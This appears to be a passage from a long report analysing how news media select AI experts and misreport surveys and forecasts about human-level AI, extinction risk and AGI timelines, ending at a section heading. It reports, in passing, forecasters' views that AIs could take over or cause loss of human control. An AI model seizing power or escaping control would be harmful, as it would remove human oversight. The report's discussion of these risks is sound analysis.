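*Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies et al., 2026) has the most detailed recent count of the people journalists quote. It covers 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers and magazines published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software picked out personal names, and a coder recorded each quoted person's employer, sector and type of expertise. Across 689 of the articles, 860 people made 1,247 appearances that each included at least one statement about language models.

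People from companies made up 30.1 percent of these appearances and scientists 29.8 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians and officials made up 12 percent. When Lüders and colleagues counted scientists at places such as Google DeepMind as industry instead of science, industry's share rose to 34.4 percent and science's fell to 25.5 percent. They could not confirm that all of these scientists worked for profit-making companies.

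The count by type of expertise is weighted even more towards companies. People who build AI systems appeared 301 times, people who study how the systems work 150 times, and people who assess their consequences 182 times. About half of the third group were scientists, but it also includes the novelist John Grisham, who appeared three times. These categories are less certain than the others because two coders who classified the same people agreed less often than researchers normally require for firm conclusions.

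Musk (33 appearances) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (32) led the German list, but together they accounted for only 5 percent of all appearances. Another 715 people appeared once. This looks far less concentrated than the British and American results of 2019, but the two studies selected people differently. Brennen and colleagues searched the news for a fixed list of scholars, so they could not find anyone else. Lüders and colleagues started with a set of articles and recorded everyone who appeared in them.

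In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles about AI from January to March 2024. People who work in commercial technology made up 67 percent of those quoted and 61 percent of those mentioned. According to the report's summary, *Selective Perspectives*, 6 percent of those quoted came from civil society groups. The sample included business and legal news, such as a court ruling on a lawsuit by Musk's company X.

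Lüders and colleagues also cite an older American study, by Chuan and colleagues, of 399 newspaper articles.

| Coverage | What the percentages count | Industry | Academia or science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, published 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| American newspapers, published 2019 | Articles with at least one such source | 65% | 29% |
| Ten German newspapers, 2022–24 | Appearances by people quoted on language models | 30% | 30% |
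| *The New York Times*, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Part of the remaining 33% |

The large gap between the German and New York figures, which overlap in time, does not show that German reporters are more independent. Most leading AI companies are American, so an American newspaper covers them as domestic business. Lüders and colleagues also counted only people who said something about language models, which would leave out an executive who spoke only about a lawsuit or a share price.

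*AI Experts as sources in Dutch Daily newspapers 1950-2024* (2026) covers the longest period of these studies. It examines how five Dutch newspapers used and presented AI experts over 75 years, and what those experts claimed. Its preliminary results suggest that the types of expert, their nationality and their gender changed, but don't include the size of the changes. None of the counts in these studies includes coverage of the advances of 2026, when reporters had much more reason to ask mathematicians about AI, for example.

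### How a reporter finds an expert

For the 2019 study, Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 technology journalists and five AI researchers in Britain. Much of what the journalists described was unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI.

Reporters are short of time. Finding a new source takes effort and may not produce a usable quote, so they go back to people who have answered quickly and spoken clearly before. One said that once broadcasters find somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, they tend to stick with them for too long. Some reporters at tabloids and online outlets also had to meet readership targets, which favours familiar topics.

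Companies make journalists' work easier. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. Some interviewees firmly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Universities also have press offices, but many cannot match companies' efforts.

Some reporters also admitted taking quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, which one tabloid reporter called "bridging the line with stealing". A single interview can therefore supply quotes for several newspapers, and researchers doing a content analysis count them as if each reporter had chosen the expert independently. An expert who is slightly more visible than others at first can end up far more visible, even if nobody has judged that person the best informed.

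Experts also choose whether to speak to journalists. Michael Wooldridge, who headed Oxford's computer science department, had come to see commenting on AI as part of his job. Kate Devlin of King's College London said she aims to "myth-bust" when she speaks to the public about her work, and David Hogg of Leeds wanted to give people an accurate picture of the technology and its limitations. If academics often speak to reporters for such reasons, those in the news will be more inclined to play down AI than academics in general. Three people are too few to establish that, but it is a plausible source of bias, and its effect would be opposite to that of company publicity.

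Sometimes the sources approach the journalist. Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, explained his belief that AGI was near by saying that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had been coming to him to say so, according to a Q&A published by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in April 2025. People who think AGI is about to arrive have news to tell, while a researcher who expects it in 2070, or never, has little reason to contact a columnist. A journalist who relies on the sources who get in touch will therefore hear mostly from people who think AGI is near.

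Journalists also prefer experts who speak concisely, according to research by Daniel Nölleke that Lüders and colleagues describe. Other qualities that attract journalists include prominence and reliability. The preference for concise speakers should put typical survey respondents at a disadvantage, because a forecast of a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within a few years and a 50 percent chance by mid-century is informative but makes a worse quote than "five years" or "never". Nobody seems to have tested whether experts with firmer forecasts get quoted more often.

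Reporters often look for an outsider to respond to a company's claim. Barakat found that the *Times* typically turned to industry insiders to explain what a technology could do, and presented academics and campaigners as sceptics or contrarians regardless of what they said. In one article it called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", while elsewhere it called company staff simply "AI experts". Barakat takes the word "outside" as a demotion, but readers can also learn from it that the professor has no stake in the product.

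The critic's position in the article matters too. According to USC Viterbi's *AI can help journalists find diverse and original sources* (2023), an analysis of news articles in general found that sources supply about half of the information. An article usually has one or two major sources, who each provide at least a fifth of the information, and between two and eight minor ones. Reporters often end with a quote. Most content analyses count an executive who supplies most of a story and a professor quoted in the last sentence as one source each, so they can make an article look more balanced than it is. It is unknown how often AI stories draw mostly on a company and end with a critic.

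### Famous people from outside the field

*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, concludes that few AI specialists took part in the debates that shaped public opinion and government policy, and that influential people with no technical training in AI had more effect. These people presented AI either as the solution to many problems or as the end of humanity. Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019 and studied the field's history since 1955.

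Some of the British counts fit this conclusion. In the 2019 model, scholars from outside computer science got nearly five times as many mentions as computer scientists, although there was no clear difference in the United States. Musk, who came up in about one British article in eight, runs technology companies but is not an AI researcher. Brennen and colleagues would count him as an industry source, and Galanos would count him as a non-specialist, so the two complaints are partly about the same people.

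Specialists have an obvious interest in blaming outsiders for exaggeration, but many of those Galanos interviewed admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly themselves to win funding. The interviewees also said that hype could harm their research by raising unrealistic hopes or fears. They disagreed about what AI is and whether it can be defined. A reporter who called only specialists would therefore still hear some inflated promises, and would not get a common definition of human-level AI.

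### A machine made of many stories

From a close reading of British news, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2022) argue in *What to expect when you're expecting robots* that journalists can create an impression of human-level AI without quoting anyone who predicts it. They say outlets build a persistent expectation that AI will spread through all of society, both by choosing sources and by offering comparisons. The result is what they call a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies "capable of solving nearly any problem".

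Their 2018 study shows how the sources could contribute. British outlets often presented AI as a competent solution to problems as different as cancer, renewable energy and coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one. Suppose one reporter quotes an executive on software that reads medical scans, and another quotes a different executive on a delivery robot. Both stories may be accurate, and neither product can do the other's job. But because both are called "AI", a reader can easily imagine a single system with all these abilities.

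Comparisons can have a similar effect. If an article compares the scanning software with a doctor, the reader may assume it can do everything else a doctor can. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has compared AI's importance to that of fire, which encourages people to think of AI as a single force that changes everything.

The idea explains how readers could come to expect AGI from news that never mentions it. But Brennen, Howard and Nielsen interpret the articles without measuring how many have this effect, and analyzing articles cannot show whether readers really add the stories together. The argument also fits the separate products of 2018 better than the systems of 2026. One language model can now write essays, software and mathematical proofs, so a reporter who describes a single system with many different abilities may be describing it correctly.

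### Do journalists choose experts to fit a position?

A more serious accusation is that reporters decide what to say in a story and then look for an expert to say it. Media scholars call such experts "opportune witnesses", a term that Lüders and colleagues trace to work by Lutz Hagen in 1993. If reporters do this often, the quoted experts' opinions should match the article's position more closely than they would by chance.

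In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek and colleagues (2026) studied AI coverage in three leading American dailies and found a more positive tone when only developers or sellers talked about their own tools. Reporters who want a positive story could get one by leaving out other sources. But short items about new products tend to be positive and to need only one source, so reporters may quote only the developer or seller to save time.

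In the 2018 study, right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and international rivalry, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination, bias and privacy. These are differences in subject, and a story about bias requires different experts than a story about trade, even if the reporter has an open mind about both. In the Netherlands, IO+'s *Journalists are writing in a more nuanced way about AI* describes a study of the metaphors that five daily newspapers used for AI. The researcher found no consistent line at any of them. Positive and negative metaphors appeared in the same papers, partly because many different journalists wrote about the subject. Newspapers without a fixed position on AI cannot be choosing experts to defend one, although an individual reporter could still choose experts to defend their own.

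Reporters' reliance on a few names also counts against the accusation that they pick experts for their conclusions, at least as a general explanation. Reporters who wanted agreement would have reason to search widely for an expert who suited each story, but they returned to the same few scholars, as one would expect if they were short of time. The journalists whom Brennen and colleagues interviewed were fairly frank, and some admitted lifting quotes, but none admitted in the published interviews to choosing experts for their conclusions. This is weak evidence, since people may not recognise or admit such a motive.

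A story can be one-sided even if the reporter did not choose sources for their views. A reporter who picked two respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey at random would get two who doubted that scaling would produce AGI 58 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.76), and none 6 percent of the time. German articles that quoted any source quoted slightly fewer than two on average, so many of them were bound to sound unanimous.

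To learn about intent, researchers would need information that content analysis leaves out, including whom reporters called but did not quote and what they cut from each interview. They could then check whether reporters were more likely to leave out people who disagreed with the story. The accusation may be true of particular journalists, but ordinary routines are enough to explain most of the patterns in the counts so far.

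### Nobody has counted believers and sceptics

None of these studies has published a count of quoted experts by whether they think human-level AI is possible. Brennen and colleagues recorded names and employers, and Barakat recorded sectors. Lüders and colleagues used people's statements only to classify their expertise. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) used a language model to label each story's tone as positive, negative or neutral, but tone doesn't show whether the experts think human-level AI is possible. A frightening article may rely entirely on experts who are certain it is coming. The Dutch project comes closest because it examines experts' claims, but its preliminary results do not mention feasibility.

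Whether experts work for a company or a university is an unreliable guide to whether they are believers or sceptics. Yann LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta while doubting that language models could reach human level. The same person can also promote AI's promise one week and criticise its hype another. In explaining their coding, Lüders and colleagues give Altman as their example of an industry expert, quoting a statement in which he warned that ChatGPT was still "incredibly limited".

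The tone of coverage is an equally poor guide to whom journalists quote, because a newspaper can draw most of its quotes from companies and still be critical of them. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI, and a Canadian report that found very few critical voices. Newer studies are less one-sided. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *de Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023 that found more critical reporting than earlier researchers had assumed. Vicsek and colleagues also found mostly cautious coverage, with more about everyday uses than distant futures.

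The mix of employers could nevertheless change which forecasts readers see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of people at companies and 30 percent of everyone else expect human-level AI within ten years. If companies supply 67 percent of the people quoted, as in the *Times*, about 64 percent of the quoted people will expect it. If companies supply 30 percent, as in the German newspapers, 45 percent will. This large difference would arise even if reporters in both countries chose whom to call without considering their opinions.

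The missing count is now easier to make. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, is developing a tool to audit the sources in large collections of articles, and the seven AI models it tested were surprisingly good at extracting quotes from *The New York Times* and the Associated Press. Sorting the quotes by opinion would be harder. Whoever sorts them would have to record separately whether the expert thinks human-level AI is possible, whether current methods can produce it and when it might arrive, and leave blank anything the article doesn't report. Otherwise Gary Marcus, who denies that AGI has been achieved, would be counted among those who think it is impossible.

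## How do surveys and disputes become headlines?

A news report can change a finding even if the reporter chose a good source. It may drop a condition, add a date, or attribute a view to people who never held it. In four cases from 2023 to 2026, the original question or statement can be compared with the published version.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely it was that people's inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, so at least half of those who answered said 10 percent or more.

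In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin described the survey in an essay for *The New York Times*. They asked readers to imagine boarding a plane after half of its engineers had warned of a 10 percent chance that it would crash. They wrote that the survey had questioned over 700 "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI. A month later the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *Time* that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction.

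That April, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents had answered the question, because AI Impacts had put different questions to different people. The widely reported "half" was therefore about 81 researchers.

The changes made in the retellings matter more than the small sample. AI Impacts chose at random who got the question, so the 162 should resemble all 738 respondents to within about 8 percentage points. Harari and his co-authors wrote of extinction "from future A.I. systems", which is closer to a question that other respondents got. That question did not mention loss of control, and its median answer was 5 percent. Tegmark left out disempowerment, so a researcher who expected people to survive but permanently lose all power counted as predicting their deaths. The comparison with the plane's engineers is also poor, because AI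 Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, not the people who build the leading companies' systems.

The claim itself was sounder than its sourcing. In the same 2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from high-level machine intelligence. In 2023 the share was 38 percent for that question and 51 percent for the one about loss of control. Depending on the question, a reporter could accurately have written anything from "four in ten" to "half".

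Reporters could also make the same opinions look much milder. In January 2024 *New Scientist* covered the 2023 survey under a headline about a 5 percent chance that AI will drive humans extinct, which was the median answer to the general question. Someone who remembered the earlier stories might have thought researchers had become less worried, but the medians for both questions were the same as the year before. The headline also presented a typical respondent's guess as a fact.

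### The "dead end" and the clash

In a survey published in March 2025, the AAAI asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Live Science reported in its headline that scientists agree current models are a "dead end". The headline overstates what the 76 percent said, and the word "agree" leaves out the other 24 percent.

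Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, a report for the news agency AFP, quoted the question almost word for word but used the answers to settle a different argument. He began with the company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had written that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said AGI could come as early as 2026. He then quoted Yann LeCun, who said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI. Barfield added that most academics in the field appeared to agree with LeCun, and cited the 76 percent as evidence.

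But Altman and Amodei were talking about when AGI would arrive. The AAAI asked its survey respondents about a method, without mentioning a date, so they were not judging whether Amodei was right.

The two sides were also less distinct than the word "clash" suggests. LeCun, who spoke for the academic view, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Barfield named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as exceptions to academic scepticism, but he reported their warnings about danger, which is a separate question from whether scaling works. The people in the story had not argued with each other. Altman's words came from a blog post and LeCun's from an interview a month earlier.

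Barfield did include a good explanation for the divide that doesn't assume either side is dishonest. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested that people who think present techniques are very powerful are more likely to join the companies using them. This appears well below an opening in which many researchers dismiss the companies' claims as marketing spin. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt expanded on that charge, saying businesses had made big investments that had to pay off. Companies do have that motive, but a reader can't tell from it whether their forecasts are wrong.

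The 76 percent figure continued to appear in the news long after the survey. Voss (2026) used it as evidence of current opinion in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, an October article on a little-known AI news site. Voss also wrote that the respondents were "pointing to diminishing returns" in hardware and training data. Some of them may well have had such reasons, but the percentage who ticked "unlikely" doesn't show why they did.

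### After Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

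Two days later, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) featured nine experts who, according to its full headline, were warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon". They were current or former employees of AI companies, including Hubinger, Anna Wang and Drake Thomas of Anthropic, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June.

Their statements varied more than the headline suggested. Wolfe said he did not know his probability of literal extinction, only that AI could go badly in several ways. Wang gave no date or probability, but said there was no workable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Turner reported what many other researchers believed. "Very soon" fits Coxon's warning and, if read loosely, Hubinger's.

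Zeteo found many of its experts among people who had replied to Coxon in agreement, so its list, like a list of signatures, leaves out colleagues who were not alarmed. The editors pressed the researchers on why they had taken so long to speak and whether they would really give up their shares, but did not question their forecasts.

A week later, Brown (2026) reported in the Scripps News article *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", and attributed this to "people in the artificial intelligence industry". "Within the decade" merges Coxon's "end of the decade", which was at most a little over four years away, with Hubinger's "next decade", which runs to 2036. The claim also leaves out Hubinger's number, and "could" is consistent with a risk of one in ten or nine in ten.

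Fast coverage can avoid these omissions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the day after Coxon's announcement, explained that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. It included both Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent and LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. It also quoted Hinton, whose own estimate was 10 to 20 percent, telling CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

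The science writer Philip Ball attacked the coverage as a whole in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay published in *Prospect* on 7 October. He argued that the AI industry had imposed the story of human extinction and that journalists had let it set the terms of debate. He wrote that reporters had written a great deal about Coxon's and Hubinger's remarks but had hardly asked where such claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He called Coxon a junior researcher, whereas Zeteo had introduced its nine as "top AI researchers and executives". He cited in support the linguist Emily Bender, who had objected to how news outlets were deciding who counted as an expert.

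Ball is right that building a system does not make someone an authority on the fate of humanity. The history he gives supports his conclusion less well. To show that the warnings were old, he cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who run a research institute that campaigns against superintelligence. None of them speaks for the AI industry. The explanation also has to account for the many university researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome in the AI Impacts surveys.

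Coxon had denied that the warnings were a "marketing stunt", and Thomas wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Ball accepts that insiders can be sincere, since he thinks the industry has come to believe its own myth. Their statements therefore can't easily refute his theory. The theory also leaves open whether they are right, because a belief can serve a company's interests and still be true.

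One kind of article presents the insiders' status as a reason to believe them, and the other as a reason to doubt them. Neither kind includes much about how researchers in general see the risk, although surveys had measured their views.

### Next year or 2034?

Two headlines in the autumn of 2026 suggested very different timelines for advanced AI. On 12 October, Voss reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had pushed his AGI forecast back to 2034. On 19 November, Croxton reported in the magazine *Defense One* that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. A reader of both could conclude that experts were deeply divided, or that they had moved their forecasts by seven years in five weeks.

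The 2034 figure attributed to Kokotajlo was calculated from the assumptions of his colleague Eli Lifland. It came from a forecasting model that AI Futures Project had put online around the turn of the year. A note on the model's website explained whose assumptions it used, but *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* treated the results as Kokotajlo's view. In January 2026, his median forecast for AGI was December 2030, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

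News outlets then attached the date to different events. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a version of the *Guardian* story, gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. It also said the new forecast contained no guess about when AI might destroy humanity, which contradicts its headline. The trade site TechCentral.ie repeated 2034 as the expected arrival of superintelligence. Voss's headline gave 2034 as the date for AGI, but the article below it gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence.

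Reporters also compared two different statistics, the most likely year in an old forecast and the median in a new one. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had described 2027 as the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 18 percent in 2028 and 15 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50 percent until 2029. Comparing the two would show a delay even if the forecaster had not changed any numbers. Kokotajlo did move his median back, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030, but by less than three years, not seven.

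By October the forecast was also out of date. The project's published updates can be compared, although they do not always date the same milestone. The project defines an automated coder as an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research.

| Kokotajlo's forecast as of | Milestone | Median |
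|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027, if companies go as fast as they can |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds that in April its authors also moved their median forecasts for AGI about a year and a half earlier, which would have put Kokotajlo's around the middle of 2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by August he expected the automated coder within 15 months. Kokotajlo had been moving his forecasts earlier for most of the year, so Voss was wrong about the direction as well as the date.

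Voss did cite recent test results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but much of the article's other evidence was old too. It included a 2024 remark by François Chollet, a January 2025 criticism from Gary Marcus, the March 2025 AAAI survey, and a December 2025 prediction that progress would stall by 2027. Voss dated most of these correctly in the text, but the present-tense headline made them look like a new wave of doubt.

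The November story had newer evidence behind it. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times. Under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4 percent. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

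"May arrive as soon as next year" fairly summarizes a 35 to 65 percent chance, but it would fit a 5 percent chance equally well. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's findings concern only how far AI can automate AI research, not whether a system that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. That may require data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thought that faster growth in the computing power available for experiments had probably driven some of the acceleration.

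Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reviewed the forecasts that people revised after METR's report. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the researcher Paul Christiano saw a risk that AIs could take over within a year. Mowshowitz also devoted a section to the many sceptics. The November headline thus described a real shift among some well-informed forecasters, but the phrase "experts say" made the shift sound broader than it was.

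The forecasters are partly to blame for the confusion. A scenario called *AI 2027* is easy to read as a prediction for 2027, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note about the later medians only in November 2025, seven months after publication. AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

### Four recurring frames

A media frame is the angle a story takes on an issue, including what it stresses and what it leaves out. The same few frames recur in these four cases. The cases were hand-picked, so they show how each frame distorts a result but not how common it is.

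Headlines that use the *imminent arrival* frame give the earliest date but leave out the probability. The people who said "by the end of the decade" and "as soon as next year" were both uncertain. Stories about delay use the same frame, since "pushed back to 2034" implies that AGI had a scheduled arrival date.

Writers who use the *hype* frame treat forecasts as sales pitches. Barfield uses it in the opening paragraph, and Ball applies it to warnings as well as promises. The frame draws attention to forecasters' motives and away from their accuracy, which can be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, followed by AI experts, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Readers would have done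 well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he reports that his own forecasts also underestimated progress.

Reporters who frame a dispute as a *battle between camps* tend to sort people by employer and give each group one opinion. The AFP story put a Meta scientist at the head of the academics. This framing also led reporters to present a question about method as a reply to a forecast about dates.

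*Consensus* is the opposite simplification. Phrases like "scientists agree", "half of AI researchers" and "experts say" present a range of answers as a single view. The same survey can be used to support either frame. Live Science cited the 76 percent as evidence that scientists were united, while Barfield cited it as evidence that the field was split.

### False balance

False balance means presenting two views as equally supported when the evidence or the experts are not evenly divided. Climate coverage is the standard example. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. They reported in 2004 that slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were causing the warming and the view that natural variation could explain it. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly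 divided, so reporters who followed the ordinary rule of quoting both sides misinformed their readers about the state of the science.

The advice to stop giving space to the fringe suits climate coverage better than coverage of human-level AI, because AI experts do disagree. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance and 62 percent did not. A reporter who left out either group would be hiding a large part of the field. Climate scientists can also test their explanations against warming they have already measured, while nobody has measurements of human-level AI. Even a large majority of AI researchers is therefore weaker evidence about its arrival than a similar majority of climate scientists is about the cause of warming.

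How far the comparison holds depends on the question:

- On whether human-level AI is possible at all, giving equal time to both sides probably would be false balance. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only about 1 percent of respondents said that even a 10 percent chance would never be reached.
- On whether scaling is enough, opinion in early 2025 was lopsided but not unanimous, at roughly three to one against. An article could report that ratio and quote both sides.
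- On the date there are no two sides to balance. Researchers' answers run from a few years to centuries, and a story needs the middle of that range as well as its ends.

Reporters can also mislead readers by balancing one extreme view against another. The Axios explainer was careful in most respects, but a reader who remembers only 99.99 percent and "a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust" will think no expert holds a view in between, when the median researcher in the surveys said 5 or 10 percent.

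### What the larger studies measure

Several research teams have measured frames across thousands of articles. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Its authors used "frame" in a narrower, linguistic sense, to mean a type of situation that particular words evoke. "Warn", for example, evokes a warning, with a speaker and a topic. Software labelled these situations in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI.

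Coverage rose from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, a little over six times as many, though the paper's abstract describes the rise as tenfold. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and warnings became three times as frequent relative to other frames. Two people read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent.

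Much of the increase came from concrete worries such as fraud and cheating at school. The share of these sentences that described vague threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. The rise in vague threats is the most relevant to human-level AI, because when a story mentions "the dangers of AI" without naming any, readers can supply their own.

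*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* cannot show that individual outlets became more alarmed. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection date from before ChatGPT's launch, so the later period contains a different mix of publications. An outlet that starts covering AI during a month of warnings will raise the average level of alarm even if no other outlet changes its tone.

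João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen published the second study in *Digital Journalism*. They found less hype in three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil than earlier critics had described. According to the University of Manchester, they instead found "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and told the story as a drama in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for control. All three compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

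This describes the Coxon coverage of 2026 rather well. The insiders and many of the reporters who quoted them argued about whether superintelligence would kill people, but assumed that somebody would build it. Magalhães says that the inevitability frame serves the interests of large technology companies and that newspapers should have given more space to people who resist the technology. The finding does not depend on this judgement about what journalism is for.

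The newest of the three, *The Many Morals of AI*, dates from October 2026, but the articles it analyses end in September 2024. Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman of McGill University collected 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 8,900 were mainly about AI, and the other 4,000 were for comparison. Two language models extracted the moral of each story.

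American and Canadian newspaper articles about AI had cautionary morals more often than articles from other regions, with keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "skepticism", and had morals about progress or cooperation less often. But North American news was more negative in general. The models rated 33.1 percent of its AI articles as negative, compared with 40.8 percent of its other articles. In the other regions, they rated 12.8 to 14.7 percent of AI articles as negative.

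Piper and Pearman then adjusted for how negative each article was, which shrank the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points. They conclude that general negativity explains most of the gap. The adjustment probably goes too far. Warning about AI is likely to make an article negative, so removing the negativity also removes some of the concern they wanted to measure. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence.

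The studies measured danger, inevitability and caution. None of them counted how often a story presents human-level AI as imminent, as hype, as a fight or as a consensus, and none includes coverage from 2026.

### What would have prevented the errors

A few minutes of checking would have caught most of the mistakes in the four cases. The full wording of the AI Impacts question and the number of people who answered it fit in one sentence, as does the AAAI's question on scaling.

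A reporter quoting individuals can ask each person what event they mean, by when, and how likely they think it is. If Brown had put Hubinger's number beside his deadline, readers would have known that Hubinger considered survival more likely. It also helps to say how the speakers were found, who employs them, and what financial stake they have, without treating their employer or stake as a refutation of their views.

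A report of a forecast should say when the forecast was made as well as the date it predicts. Voss could have found Kokotajlo's August forecast on the project's blog. A reporter who writes that a forecast has changed should check that the old and new forecasts come from the same person and use the same milestone and statistic.

Jonas Kaiser, in *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, complained that American journalists mostly write "AI" for both existing generative systems and hypothetical AGI, which leaves readers to fill in the difference from science fiction. His data end in November 2023, and the line between the two is harder to draw now that language models prove major theorems. His remedy, naming the system, still works, and it would have kept the 2034 date attached to superintelligence rather than AGI. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog similarly recommended tying words like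 "may" and "could" to fixed ranges of probability.

None of this has to make a headline dull or long:

| Printed claim | Check that was missing | A headline that would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction | Which question, and how many answered it? | Half of 162 AI researchers see a 10% risk of losing control for good |
| Scientists agree current models are a dead end | What were the answer options? | Three in four AI researchers doubt that scaling alone will bring AGI |
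| Nine experts warn AI could kill us all very soon | What did each person say, and who was not asked? | AI company insiders back colleague's extinction warning |
| Former OpenAI researcher pushes AGI back to 2034 | Whose forecast is it, of what, and from when? | Former OpenAI researcher now expects automated coding in 2027 |

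## What does the public believe, and does news coverage change it?

Pollsters have asked the public a great deal about AI, but only a handful of polls, mostly American, deal with human-level AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes from 2011 to early 2025 and found artificial general intelligence "almost absent" from those that collected data. More than a quarter of the studies were about the United States, and no other country accounted for as much as a tenth.

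### Whether and when

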